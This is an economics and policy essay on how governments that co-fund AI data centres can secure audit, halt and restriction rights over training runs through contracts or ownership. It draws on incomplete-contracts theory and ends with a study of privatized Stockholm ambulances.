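# Ownership and contract structures for enforcing safety conditions on publicly co-funded AI compute

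## What governments co-fund and which rights are at stake

Co-funded compute is a computing facility that a government and private investors pay for together. The facilities that matter most for AI policy are those large enough for a frontier training run, which produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time. Governments bought computers for weather forecasting, climate research and weapons simulation long before AI became an industry. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses "public compute" for any case where government funds give particular groups access to computing power, whether through a state-owned machine or a voucher for a commercial cloud service. In a co-funded facility, the state pays enough to get the project built, while private firms usually pay most of the cost and operate the facility.

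That division leaves it unclear who is in charge when something goes wrong. A training run can last for months, and partway through, officials may come to suspect that the model is dangerous or that its developer has ignored a safety condition. They may then want to inspect, limit or stop the run, but having paid for part of the facility does not by itself entitle them to do so. Whether they can depends on what the government owns and which parties signed which contracts.

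### The parts of a facility and how long they last

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that companies choose sites mainly for their electricity, and that distance from users hardly matters. A site draws its power from the public grid, from gas turbines on the premises or from both, with diesel generators for outages. The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard rack holds 72 accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI training, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries it to large chillers outdoors. OpenAI's Abilene campus in Texas, one of the largest, covers 875 acres,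 takes around two years to build and costs about $32 billion.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Fast networks connect the chips so that thousands can work on a single computation. Scheduling software assigns jobs to machines and records who used what. It accounts for little of the cost but matters a great deal for public control, because whoever administers it can end one customer's job with a command and leave everyone else's running.

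Most of the cost of building a frontier AI data center is computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The remaining $14 billion covers electrical and mechanical equipment, the building shell, labour and land.

These parts age at different speeds. In its annual accounts, Amazon (2026) spreads the cost of buildings over as much as forty years, heavy equipment over ten to thirteen, and servers and networking equipment over five to six. Some observers think even five years is too generous for AI hardware. Fortune (2026) reported one critic's argument that the chips stop covering their costs well before they are written off, and Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years. Its evidence for physical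 wear is thin, since it relies on the judgement of one unnamed Google architect. Obsolescence is a stronger argument for a short life, because a chip that works perfectly may still earn too little once competitors have a successor that runs models four or five times as fast.

The disagreement has large financial consequences. Epoch AI estimates that a facility with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, rising to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falling to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The equipment's lifespan also affects how long a public right is worth having. A claim on the land and the grid connection is still useful after several generations of chips, but a claim on the chips, which public money often funds, may be worth little after five years. In guidance that preceded its tender for large AI facilities, EuroHPC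 JU, the European Union's joint body for supercomputing, limited upfront public contributions to computing equipment and its racks, dedicated cooling and software, and excluded the building.

### Five ways in which public money enters

Governments have five main ways of paying for part of such a facility, and often combine them.

- A grant covers some of the cost of construction or equipment. The recipient owns what it builds and accepts conditions in return, sometimes including a clawback, a duty to repay if it breaks them.
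- A site lease gives a company the use of public land, often with a power connection, for a fixed term. A concession goes further, because the company builds or runs the facility on terms that the government sets.
- Under public ownership of the machines, the state buys the accelerators and engages a firm or a research institution to run them. The building may still belong to somebody else.
- Through an off-take contract the government commits in advance to buy computing time for several years. It acquires no machine, but lenders will finance a project more readily when part of its income is certain.
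- With an equity stake the government becomes a shareholder in the company that owns or runs the facility, frequently a special-purpose company, one that exists only for that project.

Depending on the arrangement, a government that co-funds compute then holds a promise, land, chips, computing hours or voting rights. Only some of these give it any say over what a tenant runs day to day.

Governments have usually attached conditions to such money for reasons other than safety. In *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, Davies and Vipra (2024) drew on interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts. They found that the most common conditions for using public compute were open publication and particular licences, though some schemes also had safety requirements and rules on development practices. Governments made little use of equity. Most schemes combined public money with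 private expertise, which Davies and Vipra considered practical but a risk to public control. Their evidence comes mainly from programmes for researchers and predates the largest co-funded projects, so it is a better guide to the conditions administrators usually set than to what a government could negotiate for a facility costing billions.

### Audit, halt and restriction

An audit right allows its holder to obtain records, enter a site or test a model to check that conditions are met. Its value depends heavily on which of these it includes. An inspector with access to electricity bills can tell that a large computation is under way. With usage logs, the inspector can see which customer is running it and on how many machines. The inspector can learn what the model can do only by testing it, which requires the developer's cooperation.

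A halt right lets a government stop a training run, or require the operator to stop it, temporarily or permanently. People easily confuse this with a financial penalty. A government that can only withhold payments or demand its grant back can make a run more expensive, but it can't stop the run if the private partners would rather pay.

A restriction right limits who may use a facility, for what purpose or at what scale. It can exclude customers from certain countries, as the European plans do, or require approval before any single job occupies more than a set share of the accelerators. Such limits work best when applied as a customer signs up or a job enters the queue, so they interrupt less than a halt does, but they depend on someone having foreseen the danger.

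### The chain from government to developer

At least two other parties usually stand between a ministry and a training run. The site owner controls the land, the building and the power connection, and the operator runs the facility day to day. The developer trains the model and may be only a tenant. One firm can fill several of these roles, but at the largest sites they are often separate. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the Abilene campus and OpenAI as its user, and Amazon as the owner of a site at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses. At Sines in Portugal, Nscale is the owner and Microsoft is the user, on a campus named after a third company, Start Campus.

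The building that houses the compute may belong to yet another party. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, leases its data centres, generally for an initial five to fifteen years, according to the copy of its accounts at edgar.tools. Bloomberg's *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy, Documents Show* (2025) reported from internal documents that Amazon drew about a fifth of its cloud computing power in 2024 from rented space in shared facilities. A facility's location also doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services.

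Each party sees and controls something different.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Whatever the law or its contracts entitle it to see | Its own payments, and anything else that law or contract allows |
| Site owner | Power use, cooling, people entering the site | The whole site, by cutting the power, usually in breach of the lease |
| Operator | Which customer uses which machines, when and how heavily | A single job |
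| Developer | The code, the data, the purpose of the run and the model's behaviour | Its own run |

A contract generally binds only those who sign it, so a government that has an agreement only with the site owner cannot enforce it against a developer two contracts away. Lawyers deal with this by passing the obligation down the chain of contracts. The government requires the owner to put an audit and halt clause in its contract with the operator, and the operator must put a matching clause in every customer's contract. If one of these contracts lacks the clause, an operator that obeys a government order to stop may have to pay damages to its own customer. Information has to travel back up the same chain, and a confidentiality clause at any point can block it. Outsiders cannot easily get this information themselves. Epoch AI can locate large data centres from satellite images of their cooling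 equipment, but it says it often does not know for sure who is using the computers inside.

The alternative, a direct agreement between government and developer, is simpler and stronger, but a developer that can rent compute elsewhere has little reason to sign one.

### Why use a contract when there are laws, and why partners object

Contractual rights cannot replace regulation. A contract covers one facility, and a developer that dislikes the terms can move its work to another, so a government that relied on contracts alone would mostly be supervising firms that had agreed to it. A law applies to every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that never took public money.

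Contract conditions can fill gaps in AI legislation, which tends to concentrate on models that companies put on the market. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the Act contains no express power to interrupt a training run. Without waiting for a legislature, the parties to a contract can cover the run directly, agree beforehand what evidence justifies a pause, and set a deadline in hours. The government also has the most bargaining power just before it commits the money, when the private side still needs something from it. Fairness is another reason for conditions. Davies and Vipra warn of "value capture", public investment that mainly benefits private interests, and recommend that governments explore conditions on those who use the machines.

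Private partners have good commercial reasons to resist halt rights. An idle facility costs almost as much as a busy one. Based on the inputs to Epoch AI's cost model, electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost, and nearly everything else must be paid whether or not the chips are running. A halt right also conflicts with the purpose of the subsidy. The European tender, quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), offers operators "exceptional revenue predictability" in return for their investment. Lenders will factor in the chance that an official switches off the largest customer. Open Future also draws on the economist Daniela Gabor's broader argument that the state has less room to direct investment when policy must satisfy investors' demands on risk and return.

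Developers also worry that inspectors might leak trade secrets or the model itself, and that a later minister might use a right obtained for safety to get cheaper computing time or a favour for a domestic firm. Economists call this second risk hold-up, the use of a partner's sunk investment to extract better terms, and the fear is reasonable when billions have already been spent. Narrow triggers and independent review would ease it, but narrower triggers are also more likely to miss the case that actually arises.

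### A facility with 75,000 accelerators

A stylised example makes the arrangements easier to compare. A facility with accelerators equivalent to 75,000 H100s costs €4.5 billion, of which €1 billion is public money. A private company operates the facility and rents most of its capacity to one developer, which has no agreement with the government.

The figures are illustrative and no such facility exists. They follow European plans for "AI gigafactories". Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the programme's deadline moved to 3 December 2026 after it drew no bids. For the smaller class of facility, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) sets a minimum of 75,000 H100 equivalents at full scale and a €1 billion ceiling on public funding. The total comes from the European Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site,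 cited by Open Future.

If the costs divide as in Epoch AI's estimate, about €3.1 billion goes into computing hardware and €1.4 billion into everything else. The €1 billion of public money is then 22 per cent of the total but close to a third of the hardware, which is also the most that the European plans allow. The hardware loses about €1.7 million in value a day if it is written off evenly over five years, or €2.8 million a day over three. These figures give a first idea of what a pause would cost, excluding lost rent and delay to the developer.

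The facility is modest by 2026 standards. Meta's Prometheus, the largest site Epoch AI had observed by the end of May, had about ten times the facility's capacity. The facility is still big enough to matter, since Epoch AI estimates that the cluster used for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, had about 100,000 H100 equivalents.

Suppose that three weeks into a run, officials learn that the developer has skipped a safety test it had publicly promised. They can write to the operator, but how the €1 billion was provided and the clauses that came with it determine whether the operator has to open its logs, whether it may interrupt its largest customer, and who bears the loss. If neither the clauses nor the law covers the case, the decision falls to whoever holds what economists call the residual control right, normally the owner of the machines.

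## Why contracts leave gaps and how ownership fills them

The economics of incomplete contracts explains why such decisions fall to the owner and when ownership is worth paying for. In his Nobel lecture, Oliver Hart recalled that the theory began when he and Sanford Grossman discussed why one firm would ever buy another when it could contract with it instead. A government that co-funds a computing facility faces a similar choice between contractual promises and ownership of the facility.

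### Specific rights and residual rights

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into two kinds. Specific rights are those the contract lists, such as a right to read usage logs. Residual rights cover everything else and come with ownership of the asset. In the paper's simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If new information makes a second print run profitable and the contract doesn't cover one, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

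Contracts have gaps like this partly because people can't foresee everything, and partly because describing even the foreseeable cases precisely takes time and money. Some facts also can't be proved in court. An official and an operator may both know that safety testing has become careless, yet neither could prove it to a judge. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable, and no court can enforce a clause that depends on it.

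Another example in the same paper is a power station next to a coal mine. The boiler runs badly on impure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in advance. Ash later turns out to be the problem. If the power company owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal has less ash. If the mine owns the power station, it can have the boiler altered to burn high-ash coal. Grossman and Hart concede that the power company could instead have bargained for the single right to choose where the miners dig. Ownership is cheaper only when many different rights might matter, each in a different situation.

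This is a reason for a government that wants safety powers to start with contracts. The right to halt a training run seems to be a single right, which a government can get without buying the facility. The case for ownership gets stronger as more decisions surround the halt, such as whether the developer may copy the half-trained model to another site, who may use the idle chips, and what has to change before the run resumes. Rights to restrict use are similar. A contract clause can ban customers from listed countries, but a power to limit any use that later proves dangerous is close to a residual right.

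Ownership does less for audits. Grossman and Hart assume that buying a company does not in itself give the buyer more information, because a contract could have allowed any audit that a parent company can order of its subsidiary. They note in a footnote that the right to audit is sometimes itself a residual right, in which case the owner does see more.

### Hold-up

Governments should not always want residual rights, because holding them can make the other side less willing to invest. Grossman and Hart analyse this effect using two firms and two dates. At the first date, each manager makes investments that are worth most inside the relationship and that no contract can specify. At the second date, the circumstances are clear, and the managers bargain over what to do and split the gain from agreement equally. Ownership determines what each manager would get if the talks failed, and therefore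 what each gets from a deal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a training run would spare the public €500 million of harm and cost the developer €200 million. If the developer controls the machines, the government has to pay it to stop, and the price is €350 million if they split the €300 million gain equally. If the government controls the machines, it stops the run and pays nothing. Now suppose the harm is only €100 million, so the run ought to continue. A government in control can still threaten to stop it, and under the same split the developer will pay €150 million to continue, which is known as hold-up. A developer who expects hold-up will spend less on preparing the run or take it elsewhere.

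Grossman and Hart conclude that when a contract leaves decisions open, control should go to the party to whom those decisions matter, provided the other party hardly cares about them. If each firm cares mainly about how it uses its own assets, the two should stay separate. In most cases both parties care, so every arrangement discourages someone's investment, and the best one does the least damage. At a facility where private partners contribute most of the money and skill, this favours private ownership with some rights reserved for the public funder.

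In this example, the run stops or continues as it should whoever is in control, and only the payments differ. This result assumes that both sides know the same facts and bargain at no cost, which is hard to accept when a dispute over a suspected danger may have to be settled within hours. If there is no time to bargain, the owner's preference decides whether the run stops, so ownership probably matters more for halts than the basic model implies.

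### Ownership as the power to exclude

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as a single power, the power to exclude other people from an asset. A firm's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the machines, whereas a customer of an independent firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Likewise, a government that owns the accelerators can replace an operator who ignores an order to halt. If it has only a service contract, it can't dismiss the operator without losing access to the facility.

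Their main example is set on a luxury yacht. A chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. Each person whose consent the chef needs to profit from the skill takes a share of the return. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give him 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, because anyone can replace the skipper. He then expects 120 and learns the cuisine.

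For the same reason, one party should own assets that are useless without each other. Hart and Moore consider the case where different people own the yacht's galley and hull, and find that it is always better for one person to own both. A data centre's chips, building and power connection are nearly as dependent on one another. If a government owns only one of them, the project also needs the government's consent, which discourages investment. But this kind of ownership can also give a government a veto when its contribution is small.

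Two things limit what a public owner gains. First, a developer that is shut out but has a copy of its half-trained model may find other accelerators, in which case exclusion only delays the run. Second, possession can matter more than title. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out in a footnote to *The Proper Scope of Government* that if a government owns a prison but sells a company the right to run it for a number of years, the company has residual control for those years. A state that buys chips and hands them to an operator on a ten-year contract may therefore give up the control it paid for over the chips' whole useful life.

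Hart and Moore also separate control from profit. Anyone who wants a share of a firm's income can get it by contract, so a government may have a large claim on a facility's earnings and no say over the computing jobs it runs, or the reverse.

### A model of cost and quality

The 1997 paper applies these ideas to the question of when a government should run a public service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. A manager provides a basic service at a fixed price under an enforceable contract, and can also put effort into two things the contract doesn't cover.

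- Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e).
- Effort i goes into improving quality. It adds β(i), after deducting what the improvement costs to provide.

The effort itself costs e + i. Both sides can observe all of this but can't prove it in court, and neither kind of change breaches the contract. Society's net gain is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. It is largest when the last unit of each effort brings in exactly what it costs. With a prime mark for the gain from one more unit, the social optimum is

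c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

Under private ownership the manager can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving. Improvements are different, because the government has to agree to pay for them, and the two sides split the gain. The manager therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which gives

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The first condition no longer includes the harm b, so the manager cuts too much. The manager also improves too little, because half the benefit goes to the government.

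Under public ownership the manager is an employee and needs approval for both kinds of change. The government can also carry out part of any idea with a replacement. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager. The two sides bargain over that share and split it, so the manager maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i, and the conditions become

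(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

The harm again affects the decision, because the government considers it before approving a cut. But the manager now receives at most half of any gain, so he makes too little effort of both kinds. Quality effort is lower than under private ownership unless λ equals 1, meaning the manager is irreplaceable.

Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues show that private ownership is better when cost cuts barely harm quality, or when there is little to cut and public managers are easy to replace. Public ownership is better when the harm from cuts nearly cancels the savings and either public managers have about as much reason to innovate as private ones or innovation can add little to quality.

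The model's weak spot is λ, because *The Proper Scope of Government* assumes, without explaining why, that the state can replace its managers more easily than it can replace a contractor. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues that public managers lack control rights and that their incentives are weak because public-sector budgets are softer. If that is right, a public computing centre with a strict budget might do better than the model predicts.

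### Unspecified safety work on a training run

Suppose one company both runs a co-funded facility and trains a model there. Its contract requires a safety evaluation before release but leaves out testing during training. The company's cost-cutting effort goes into finding ways to test fewer intermediate versions, keep logs for less time and employ fewer night staff. Its quality effort goes into finding better ways to detect dangerous abilities during the run. In millions of euros, let c(e) = 20√e and β(i) = 20√i, and let λ be 0.8. Each euro saved does a fixed amount of harm to the public, so b(e) is that amount times c(e).

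If each euro saved does 80 cents of harm, a private owner sets 10/√e equal to 1 and spends €100 million on cost-cutting, which saves €200 million and does €160 million of harm. A public manager solves 0.4 × 0.2 × 10/√e = 1 and spends less than €1 million. The table gives the results for this case and a milder one, rounded to the nearest million.

| | Savings | Harm to safety | Gain from better safety methods | Cost of effort | Net gain |
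|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 cents of harm per euro saved** | | | | | |
| Social optimum | 40 | 32 | 200 | 104 | 104 |
| Private ownership | 200 | 160 | 100 | 125 | 15 |
| Public ownership | 16 | 13 | 80 | 17 | 67 |
| **10 cents of harm per euro saved** | | | | | |
| Social optimum | 180 | 18 | 200 | 181 | 181 |
| Private ownership | 200 | 20 | 100 | 125 | 155 |
| Public ownership | 72 | 7 | 80 | 29 | 116 |

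Public ownership is clearly better in the first case. In the second, the private facility is cheaper and slightly safer, because its better methods outweigh its extra cuts. With these functions, the two are equal at about 46 cents of harm per euro saved. The functions are invented, so the threshold itself isn't significant, but the example shows that a government would need to know how much damage results from each euro saved on safety work the contract doesn't specify.

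Frontier AI might fall outside the range of cases that Hart and colleagues study. They assume that a cut never does more harm than it saves, and mention that the opposite case is easy to analyse. Skipping a test could let a dangerous model through and cause harm worth many times the saving. If each euro saved caused €1.50 of harm, the private owner in the example would make the same cuts as before, and society would lose €125 million. A public owner would refuse every cut and still gain €64 million from better methods.

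Writing more into the contract also changes the result. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers, even though quality matters greatly, because a buyer can insist on well-specified performance requirements. Similarly, an operator cannot quietly drop a safety test that a compute contract defines precisely. Audit rights help most here, because they let the government find out whether the operator ran the tests. Ownership still matters for safety work that nobody can define well enough to put in a contract.

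The paper's model barely addresses emergency stops, but two of its applications do. If a private contractor ran foreign policy, the government would have to pay the contractor for every change of course, whereas it can give a civil servant new instructions. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, perhaps until it was too late. The developer in the 75,000-accelerator example had broken a public promise but possibly no contract term. A party to the contract would have had to find a breach before acting, while an owner could have acted on the suspicion.

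### Who values safety most

Hart and colleagues assume that the contractor doesn't care about quality for its own sake, but some developers say they care a great deal about safety. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, study the case where both parties care. They find that ownership should go to whoever values the public good more, even if the other party makes all the investment.

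They illustrate this with a school. A government can spend 2 on an improvement worth 1 to itself and 5 to a charity, which has money but can't make the improvement. If the government owns the school, it will keep the improved school running whether or not the charity pays. The charity gets its 5 for nothing, and the government, which foresees this, doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, the improvement is worthless unless the two keep working together. They split the total of 6 equally, so the government invests because it gets back 3 after spending 2.

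A government is responsible for everyone a dangerous model might hurt, so it probably values safety more than any single developer does. But the argument applies only to a good that benefits both parties whoever controls it, and most of the money from a trained model goes to its developer. When a project also yields private gains, Besley and Ghatak find that the investor should own it unless the public part is important enough. A partner that cares only about profit should own it if its investment matters sufficiently more than the government's. These results favour developer ownership for an ordinary commercial run and state ownership when the main risk falls on the public. The government could instead control only the safety decisions, but Besley and Ghatak's model doesn't divide control in this way.

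The paper also covers joint ownership, under which the project can't continue unless both parties agree, so each in effect has a right to halt it. This encourages investment by the party that cares less about the project, because the other can't benefit from that party's work without reaching a deal, but it discourages investment by the party that cares more. Joint ownership can be the best arrangement when the less committed party makes the more important investment, which fairly describes a commercial developer in a safety partnership. The advantage may disappear if the partners disagree about what makes a project good. Besley and Ghatak give the example of religious and secular schooling, but differing views of what counts as adequate safety testing would also fit.

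### Control that depends on a signal

In the cases so far, one party has control from start to finish. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies contracts in which control can change hands between an entrepreneur with no money and an investor who cares only about financial returns. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives a worked version about stopping a project.

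The entrepreneur gets $100 of personal benefit from continuing, such as satisfaction and reputation, and 10 per cent of the cash. If continuing loses $200, the project should end, but the entrepreneur would keep going because stopping would save him only $20 in cash and lose him $100 in personal benefit. If continuing loses $80, the project should go on, but the investor would close it. Neither would make the right decision in both cases. To solve this, they can agree on a signal in advance and give the investor control when it suggests that the losses outweigh the personal benefit.

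Bargaining could correct some mistakes. With $200 at stake, the investor could pay the entrepreneur between $80 and $180 to stop. In the other case, the entrepreneur would have to pay the investor to let him continue, and he has no money. The theory therefore matters most where one side can't afford to buy the decision it wants. A ministry with a fixed budget may be in that position if it can stop a run only by compensating a large developer.

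Venture capital contracts look much like this. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 young companies. Investors often gained control of the votes or the board when earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and gave up most of their control when the company did very well. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result on contingent control needs an additional condition, so the theoretical case is less general than it first appeared.

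For compute, this suggests leaving the developer in charge of ordinary runs, with the power to halt or restrict runs passing to the government if the model fails an agreed test or the developer misses one. An audit right is then essential, because somebody has to observe the signal, which must also be hard to manipulate. Hart notes that an entrepreneur who expects to lose control after good results has less reason to work for them, and may doctor the accounts to make results look bad. Similarly, a developer that loses control whenever it reports a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Independent testers, or a trigger that treats a missing test as a failed one, would reduce the problem.

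### Authority without information

A party with an undisputed right to decide may still not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal chooses her favourite project, while an uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly.

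If officials understand what is happening at a facility 10 per cent of the time and the operator does 90 per cent of the time, then officials with full legal authority make the real decision in only 10 per cent of cases. The operator makes it in 81 per cent, and in the remaining 9 per cent neither knows enough to act. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the agent, here the operator, and a small safety office overseeing a fast-moving run would face both.

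They also consider an agent who may start without permission and a principal who may step in later at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the damage exceeds that cost. Most halt rights work this way. The more compensation, idle hardware or embarrassment a stop would cause the government, the more damage it will tolerate before using the right. Requiring approval before a run starts avoids this, but gives the agent less reason to develop good projects.

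The hardest problem is getting the information. If a principal can overrule an agent whose aims differ from hers, he tells her less, because what he reveals makes her more likely to overrule him. If a government acquires a halt right but relies on voluntary briefings, those briefings may get worse. The government therefore needs a compulsory audit right and staff who can understand what they receive.

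The halt right can help to enforce it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the uninformed principal defers to the agent because she expects even his favourite project to benefit her somewhat. They point out in a footnote that if some plausible projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces hard evidence ruling those out. A government could do the same by making a run's next stage conditional on test results. This works only if officials are prepared to refuse approval while they lack that evidence.

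### Whether a better contract could do the job

All these models assume that contracts have gaps, an assumption economists debated in the late 1990s. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole published the main challenge, *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, in 1999. They argued that people may be unable to describe future events, but the models require them to foresee how much they might gain or lose, because otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. Knowing the possible gains and losses is enough to write a contract based on reports. After the event, each party announces what it is worth to them. If the announcements conflict, the contract takes the parties through further choices and fines, designed to leave a liar worse off than someone who tells the truth. The contract can then reach the same result as one that described the event from the beginning, and ownership has no special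 role.

Oliver Hart and John Moore replied the same year in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* that the threats that keep people honest usually involve outcomes that are bad for both sides, so when the time comes both would rather renegotiate. Unless the parties can commit not to, the threats aren't credible. Hart and Moore showed that as the number of possible situations grows, even the best contract may do hardly better than no contract.

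Neither side clearly won the dispute. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) identified a tension between two standard assumptions, that people are rational enough to calculate every payoff and that they find it too costly to write the relevant clauses. But Aghion and Tirole had already found that, when the agent doesn't respond to money, the best complete contract in their setting simply assigns authority to one party or the other. Hart and Moore's reply seems stronger for compute, because a ministry and a firm it has subsidised will deal with each other for years and can always agree to drop an awkward penalty, and because no finance ministry is likely to accept a scheme of fines for reporting the wrong number.

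Maskin and Tirole's argument is still useful in practice, because a contract can set a procedure for events it can't define. A contract that fails to define a dangerous model can name an arbiter and require the run to pause while the arbiter decides. Shleifer (1998) argues in *State versus Private Ownership* that contracts and regulation can meet many of the social goals cited in favour of state ownership. He prefers private owners mainly because they have a stronger incentive to innovate and contain costs.

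### Officials with aims of their own

The case for public control also depends on who exercises it. In the basic model, the official wants exactly what society wants. Hart and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper and find two opposite dangers.

A corrupt politician privatises too much. Whoever buys a facility expects half the surplus from later bargaining with the government, and will pay a bribe of up to that amount to get it cheaply. Nobody would pay a bribe to manage a public facility, because the politician's successor might be honest and dismiss the manager before any contract exists. A politician who needs votes keeps too much in public hands, where it is easier to give supporters jobs or higher wages. Hart and colleagues take this second argument from earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny, whose *Politicians and Firms* (1994) treats control over a company as a way for politicians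 to win support. Laziness has much the same effect as corruption, since an official who writes a poor contract and never enforces it ties the public to bad terms.

In a compute deal, a corrupt minister might give a well-connected firm a large grant with weak safety conditions. A minister who needs votes might use a halt right to extract jobs for a marginal constituency. Developers already fear this kind of misuse.

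Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal can compromise by handing a decision to an intermediary whose aims lie between hers and the agent's. The agent then has less to fear and more reason to take part. A safety institute with its own budget and published criteria could fill that role for decisions about halts. It would need enough independence to resist the minister and enough technical staff to avoid depending on the developer.

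### Partners who can refuse

Even a trustworthy government can't have every right it would like, because private partners must expect to get their money back. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the best contract is the one that divides control to create the most value, among contracts on which the investor at least breaks even.

In the 75,000-accelerator example, private partners contribute €3.5 billion. Suppose they expect income worth €4 billion in today's money. If the government could close the facility at will, and closure would cost them €2 billion, they would refuse to invest if they thought the chance of closure was above 25 per cent. If the government could only pause a run for thirty days, and each pause cost them €100 million, they could expect up to five pauses and still break even. The government could still obtain a broad right, but it would have to pay for it with a larger contribution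 or compensation for stops.

Hart and colleagues add that a contractor might in principle pay the government up front for the profits it will later extract by hold-up, but often can't raise the money. A government could likewise offer to compensate partners for every possible misuse of its powers, but few treasuries would sign such an open-ended promise, and lenders would doubt it if they did. Partners can also stay away, as they did in Korea, where tenders for a national computing centre with a public majority stake attracted no bidders.

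## What privatized services show about safety and quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts that private contractors will match or beat public providers on anything the contract specifies, but may do worse on what it leaves out. Nobody has tested this on AI training runs, but researchers can check it against services that governments have handed to private firms, such as ambulances, prisons and water networks. Safety or security was a central concern in two others, Britain's railway tracks and America's uranium enrichment.

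Simple comparisons of public and private providers can mislead because the two rarely serve the same people. A private hospital may have better results only because its patients are healthier. The most useful studies are those in which people were assigned to providers almost at random.

### Faster ambulances and more deaths

The clearest test comes from Stockholm County, where both public and private providers run ambulances. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) covers almost 1.1 million dispatches between 2009 and 2016, of which private firms handled close to 60 per cent. The firms had won five-year contracts at auction for an almost entirely fixed annual payment, so they gained little or nothing by taking more patients. Patients can't choose their ambulance, and the dispatcher normally sends the nearest available one, whoever owns it.

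Private ambulances mostly covered the suburbs, where patients were younger. To remove this difference, Knutsson and Tyrefors compared only patients who had called from the same block, an area of about 190 by 130 metres. Within a block, whether a patient got a private or a public ambulance depended largely on which one happened to be free and nearby. Of the 36 patient characteristics they checked, only two differed significantly between private and public ambulance patients, about as many as would be expected by chance.

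The county could fine a firm whose crews took more than 90 seconds to set off for an emergency, and it monitored how long they took to reach the patient. Private crews set off 8 seconds sooner than public crews and arrived 61 seconds sooner, about 8 per cent faster on both measures. They cost €94 per hour of service, against €117 for the public provider.

None of the fines depended on whether patients survived. Patients who got a private ambulance were 0.1 percentage points more likely to die within a day and 0.42 points more likely to die within three years. About 31 per cent of all patients died within three years. Private firms served around 100,000 patients a year, so the three-year difference amounts to roughly 420 additional deaths for each year of service.

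The private crews were 35 per cent more likely to record a vague diagnosis such as "general other". They identified fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease and left 32 per cent more patients at home. Judging by hospital admissions, about a third of these extra patients needed a hospital bed. For cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, the diagnoses didn't differ.

Knutsson and Tyrefors trace this to staffing. Turnover at the private firms was two-thirds higher, and their employees worked at least 17 per cent more hours for about 10 per cent more pay. The contract required a specialist nurse in every emergency ambulance but did not ensure the nurse was rested or experienced. Outsourcing saved at most €6.2 million a year, while the lowest estimate of the value of the lost health was €10 million.

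The study's evidence on deaths is stronger than its explanation for them. Some of its information on working conditions comes from newspapers and trade unions, and several of its staff comparisons are imprecise. It also covers one public provider and only two or three private firms at a time, so part of the gap may reflect how those organisations were run.

Private ambulances had lower mortality in the raw figures because their patients were younger. A county official reading those figures would have concluded that the private service was safer as well as faster and cheaper. Researchers needed the location of every call, linked medical and death records, and years of data to compare the services block by block and find that the private one was less safe.

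A better contract might have prevented the deaths. Stockholm made large changes to its requirements in 2017, and *Upphandla bättre* ("Procure better"), a grant application (Tyrefors 2024), proposed to repeat the comparison with data from 2017 to 2023. The IFN's *Procure Better* page lists the project as current, and the application gives its end date as July 2027. Without its results, nobody knows whether ambulance care is inherently hard to contract for or whether the county wrote a poor contract.

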